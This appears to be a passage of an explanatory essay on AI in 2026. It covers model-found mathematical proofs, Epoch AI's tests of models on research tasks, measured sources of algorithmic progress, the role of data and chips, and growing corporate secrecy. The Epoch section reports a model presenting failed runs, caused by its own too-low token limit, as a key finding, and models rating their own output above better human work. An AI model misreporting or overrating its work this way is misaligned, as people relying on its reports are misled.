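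VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with at most n^k additions and multiplications, for some fixed k. VNP includes everything in VP, and it also includes the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not in VP, which would make the two classes different. His conjecture is the algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ, which says that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly.

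Anthropic's model proved that the permanent needs at least this many operations, where c is a constant:

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

In the right-hand form, the power of n rises as n grows, so no fixed power is enough. With c set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the bound is n² when n is 2⁸, n³ when n is 2²⁷ and n¹⁰ when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either bound, so the exact difficulty remains unknown.

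One well-known research programme had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced geometry. Anthropic's proof uses almost none, according to Computational Complexity. It splits the problem into two cases, and settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other with diagonalisation, an old technique that builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place.

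The proof does not settle whether P equals NP, because additions and multiplications may be much weaker than general computation. For example, one can quickly test whether an algebraic formula is always zero by putting in random numbers, because a formula that is not always zero will almost certainly give a non-zero result. The corresponding problem for logical formulas, testing whether one is ever true, is as hard as any problem in NP.

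### What the proofs count against

These results add to the evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems. They also show that long outputs can be correct. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, ironically borrows "stochastic parrots" from Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase in 2021 for models that string words together without reference to meaning. Aaronson observes that none of the AI results checked by Lean had to be withdrawn, while several unchecked ones did. Models still make mistakes in mathematics, but a reliable checker stops those mistakes from spreading.

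In September, OpenAI announced that a model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. These questions bear on how much of the theorem the model worked out independently, not on whether it is true, and the origin of an idea can be harder to establish than the correctness of a proof.

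The novelty of the methods is also debatable. The tools in the unit distance result already existed, although their use on that problem seems to have been new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Most human proofs also combine known tools, so the same limit on originality applies to most mathematicians.

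None of the proofs contradicts the theorems about what transformers can do without written steps, or the reversal curse, which concerns what one kind of training stores. The proofs do not refute a thesis about understanding either, because Højer could accept all of them and still call the process inference. Mathematics is also a favourable case for Bender and Koller's opponents, because a formal proof depends on rules for symbols and needs no contact with physical objects.

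In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to multiply large numbers and that a system that could check the proofs in his papers was a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he had not imagined that models would find the proofs themselves. He still expects P versus NP to need new techniques that AI will not find on its own. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares setting language models to work on the problem to getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon.

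A reader replied that the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, since a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. People proved it centuries later, using techniques that nobody had when Kepler stated it. Aaronson thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could come soon but will not guess when. Fortnow's claim is a forecast that only a proof found by AI would refute.

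### What still fails

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria in the October 2026 round. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if a person had submitted them, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so the score does not mean that they could do 65% of the work.

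In one error of judgement, Astra ran a small experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. But Epoch had already dropped a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

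In November, Hong reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

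The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 suggests that these weaknesses may be temporary too. They also fit the way developers train reasoning models, which works best when a program can check the answers. No program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing or which of ten findings belongs at the top of a report. A model could judge these things itself, but its judgments are unreliable if it rates its own first draft above better work.

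## What the milestone papers leave out

The language models of 2026 can do much that researchers once thought impossible. This progress came from better data, more chips and engineering, as well as from the series of ideas that reading lists emphasize, roughly one per paper. Measurements suggest that a few of those ideas saved a great deal of computation and most of the others saved little. Papers describe the data, chips and engineering less fully than the ideas, and the leading companies now keep many of the details secret.

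### How much the ideas were worth

Researchers measure the value of an idea by the training compute it saves. If a new design reaches the same loss with half the compute, it has an efficiency gain of 2.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the total gain from better methods, using about 230 models published since 2012. The researchers fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which parameters and training tokens become more effective at a constant rate each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023 this adds up to about a 22,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a million-fold, so it contributed more than better methods did. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data showed a gain that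 large.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the gain in experiments. They replaced components of a small transformer, such as the position encoding and the normalisation step, with older ones. Most of the newer components gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. The product of the separate gains, including the one from replacing recurrent networks, was 21.7, but all the changes combined gave only 7.9.

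The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, at a range of sizes. They extrapolated the results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. The revised version of the study gives these gains:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
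| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the gains multiply. Two changes make up 88% of the total, and each is the subject of a milestone paper. This is good evidence that reading lists include the right papers on efficiency.

The Chinchilla figure measures the gain for developers who had been following an earlier milestone, the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, and nobody knows how many had. Gundlach and colleagues also calculated it from Chinchilla's published formula, which contained errors. At the 2023 budget, Kaplan's advice gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens. The corrected formula gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, and with it the gain from switching is a factor of about 2.4.

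### Why the gains depend on scale

The transformer's advantage grows with compute because its loss falls faster. With C as the training compute and 1.9 as the unavoidable loss, the fitted formulas are:

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Under these formulas, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the later improvements, unlike the switch from LSTMs, helped about equally at every size tested.

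One invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. If developers trained ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts and invented nothing else, their efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers.

This may explain why Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's own gain at only 7.2. In their formula, a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, so an advantage that grew with size would mostly have counted as general progress over time.

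The 2023 estimate extrapolates the trend by a factor of more than 100,000 in computation, since the largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ operations. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485 instead of 3,360, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860. Both figures hold the results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed.

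Other choices could have biased the result in either direction. The models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which gave transformers little chance to use their strength on longer texts. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and LSTMs might have scaled better if they had been studied as much.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the 22,000 estimate, says that scale probably matters but that this has not been proven. It also reports a criticism that the earlier estimate of annual progress could be up to nine times too high, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as conclusively proven, which is a stronger claim than experiments on such small models can support. If the finding holds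 for large models, a better algorithm may be of little use to a laboratory that lacks the compute to exploit it.

### Data, chips and engineering

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training data throughout, so their experiments could not measure the value of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly documented training recipes from 2019 to 2025 and public text collections from the same years, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes.

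The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens and was an open copy of WebText, the pages linked from Reddit that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its creators filtered it with methods such as training a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

Data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb more of it, and strict filtering could force the large model to train on the same pages many times. Which data is better also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that added program code, patents and legal opinions to web text, did worse than the Reddit pages, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) suggests that the 2023 model Llama 2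 would probably beat the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Developers have chosen data to improve the abilities that people measure, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from a closer match between training data and tests.

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, observe that scale has received much more attention than data, which researchers have long considered less prestigious to work on. Comparing famous models does not separate the effects of scale and data. Accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 70.1% with BERT to 95.7% with PaLM. But PaLM had about 1,600 times as many parameters and trained on more than 200 times as much text, which may have included the test questions.

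Engineering advances are even harder to see in these figures. FlashAttention speeds up training and makes long texts more practical, but it does about as many operations as ordinary attention, so its efficiency gain by this measure is about 1, meaning no improvement. Other work keeps long training runs stable or splits a model across thousands of processors. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by making more compute usable, citing mixtures of experts as one example. Their figure of 3.7 for recipes therefore understates what that research achieved.

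Chips rarely appear in the story after AlexNet, although the million-fold growth in training compute contributed most in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years, would have produced only a 32-fold increase in a decade. The rest had to come from processors better suited to neural networks, more processors and longer training runs.

### What companies stopped publishing

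The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, design, training compute and main data sources, but OpenAI kept the model private and sold access to it. Researchers paid to send it prompts through an application programming interface (API). Some called this work "API science" and questioned whether anyone could reproduce the results.

OpenAI left out more about GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model is a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with human feedback. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, how the dataset was built and further details of the training. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. Data Center Dynamics' *As OpenAI releases GPT-4, Microsoft details Azure AI infrastructure behind it* could add little about the hardware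 except that OpenAI trained its systems on Microsoft's cloud.

Outsiders tried to supply the missing details. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure* gave a parameter count, a description of the training data and reasons for the design. Such accounts may be right, but readers can't check them as they could check a paper.

Both stated reasons for secrecy have some merit. A company that spends heavily on a method gives competitors an advantage by publishing it, and details that help competitors could also help people who would misuse a model. But readers can't tell from the report how much each reason mattered. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can no longer measure progress well. Epoch AI notes that researchers often don't know how much compute went into a model, and that there is too little public information about training after pretraining to estimate a trend.

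Much of the public record now comes from developers who release their models' parameters. DeepSeek's papers explain its reinforcement learning in detail, while OpenAI announced o1 without naming the algorithm. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo, a fully open model built partly because ChatGPT had shown how far ahead OpenAI was. Patel and Han could run their experiment only because groups like the Allen Institute had published recipes and data. Their results therefore describe public methods, and the leading companies may have better ones.

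Published papers are also an imperfect record of who discovered what. For example, players of a text game got GPT-3 to reason step by step well before the best-known papers on the technique appeared.

### What people expected at the time

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing. Few remembered the transformer paper as an obvious turning point. Thomas McCoy recalled colleagues dismissing transformers in 2017 as "just a flash in the pan". Raymond Mooney thought the design was conceptually wrong for language and did not foresee how much a large amount of data would help it. But Nazneen Rajani, a student who discussed the paper in Mooney's reading group, remembered thinking it looked like a turning point.

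GPT-3 made a stronger impression. Chris Callison-Burch found that it could do tasks that doctoral students had spent years on, and estimated that one student's five years of work would now take a month. Christopher Potts set out to show colleagues that it was a party trick, and had to admit it was more than that.

These are memories of events up to eight years earlier, and what happened later may have shaped them. A survey from 2022 is better evidence because people answered it before they knew about ChatGPT. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree:

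| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

Half the researchers also thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar. The papers on GPT-3, chain of thought, InstructGPT and Chinchilla were all out by then, but they had not yet convinced the field that scale was enough. Researchers overestimated by 30 percentage points the share of their colleagues who believed in scaling, perhaps because its supporters were more prominent in public debate.

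The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those eligible. Americans were overrepresented, and 73% of respondents worked in universities, while companies had built most of the largest models. The low support for scaling may still have been right, because the statement was about solving every important problem with existing techniques alone, and models have since also improved through new training methods. The expectation about grammar has held up less well, since none of the later milestones relies on explicit linguistic structure.

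A history assembled from successful papers leaves out the work researchers abandoned. Julian Michael, who led the survey, told Quanta Magazine that people dropped many projects when BERT came out. Potts, who used to work on classifying the sentiment of sentences, said such questions had gone from central to peripheral. At a conference a week after ChatGPT's release, people asked whether that conference would be the field's last. Anna Rogers was less impressed by the change, pointing out that since about 2013 researchers had been training models on large amounts of text in the hope that what the models learned would help with other tasks.

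### Repeated claims and the case for the canon

Rogers and Sasha Luccioni examined five claims that researchers often repeat without qualification. The claims are that language models are robust, give the best available results, succeed mainly because of scale, are a general-purpose technology like electricity, and have emergent properties. Rogers and Luccioni do not call the claims entirely false.

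GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, well below the 84.6 of RoBERTa, a fine-tuned relative of BERT. People who repeat only that GPT-3 was a breakthrough leave this out and may assume that it beat fine-tuned models.

Rogers and Luccioni found conflicting definitions of emergent properties. Some researchers use the term for abilities a model was not trained to have, and others for abilities it learned from its training data. To show that an ability did not come from the data, researchers would need to know what the data contained, which is impossible with models like GPT-4. This objection is weaker for the open mathematical problems that models solved in 2026. Rogers and Luccioni also advise against using closed models as a standard of comparison, because nobody can repeat an experiment once the developer has changed or withdrawn the model.

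Teachers still have good reasons to use the canon. freeCodeCamp's *AI Paper Review* gives each GPT model one lesson: pretraining for the first, doing tasks without examples for GPT-2, learning from a prompt for GPT-3, and aligned systems that also handle images for GPT-4. These lessons are easy to remember, and the papers for the first three explain a method and test it. Later papers also use ideas from earlier ones, so a student who reads them in order has less to learn at each step.

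The sequence of papers is less reliable as an explanation of why models improved. GPT-2 had more parameters, but it was also trained on a carefully chosen collection of web pages. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, following a method it had already described for InstructGPT. A course can fill some of the gaps by adding OLMo to the usual papers, because students can inspect its data.
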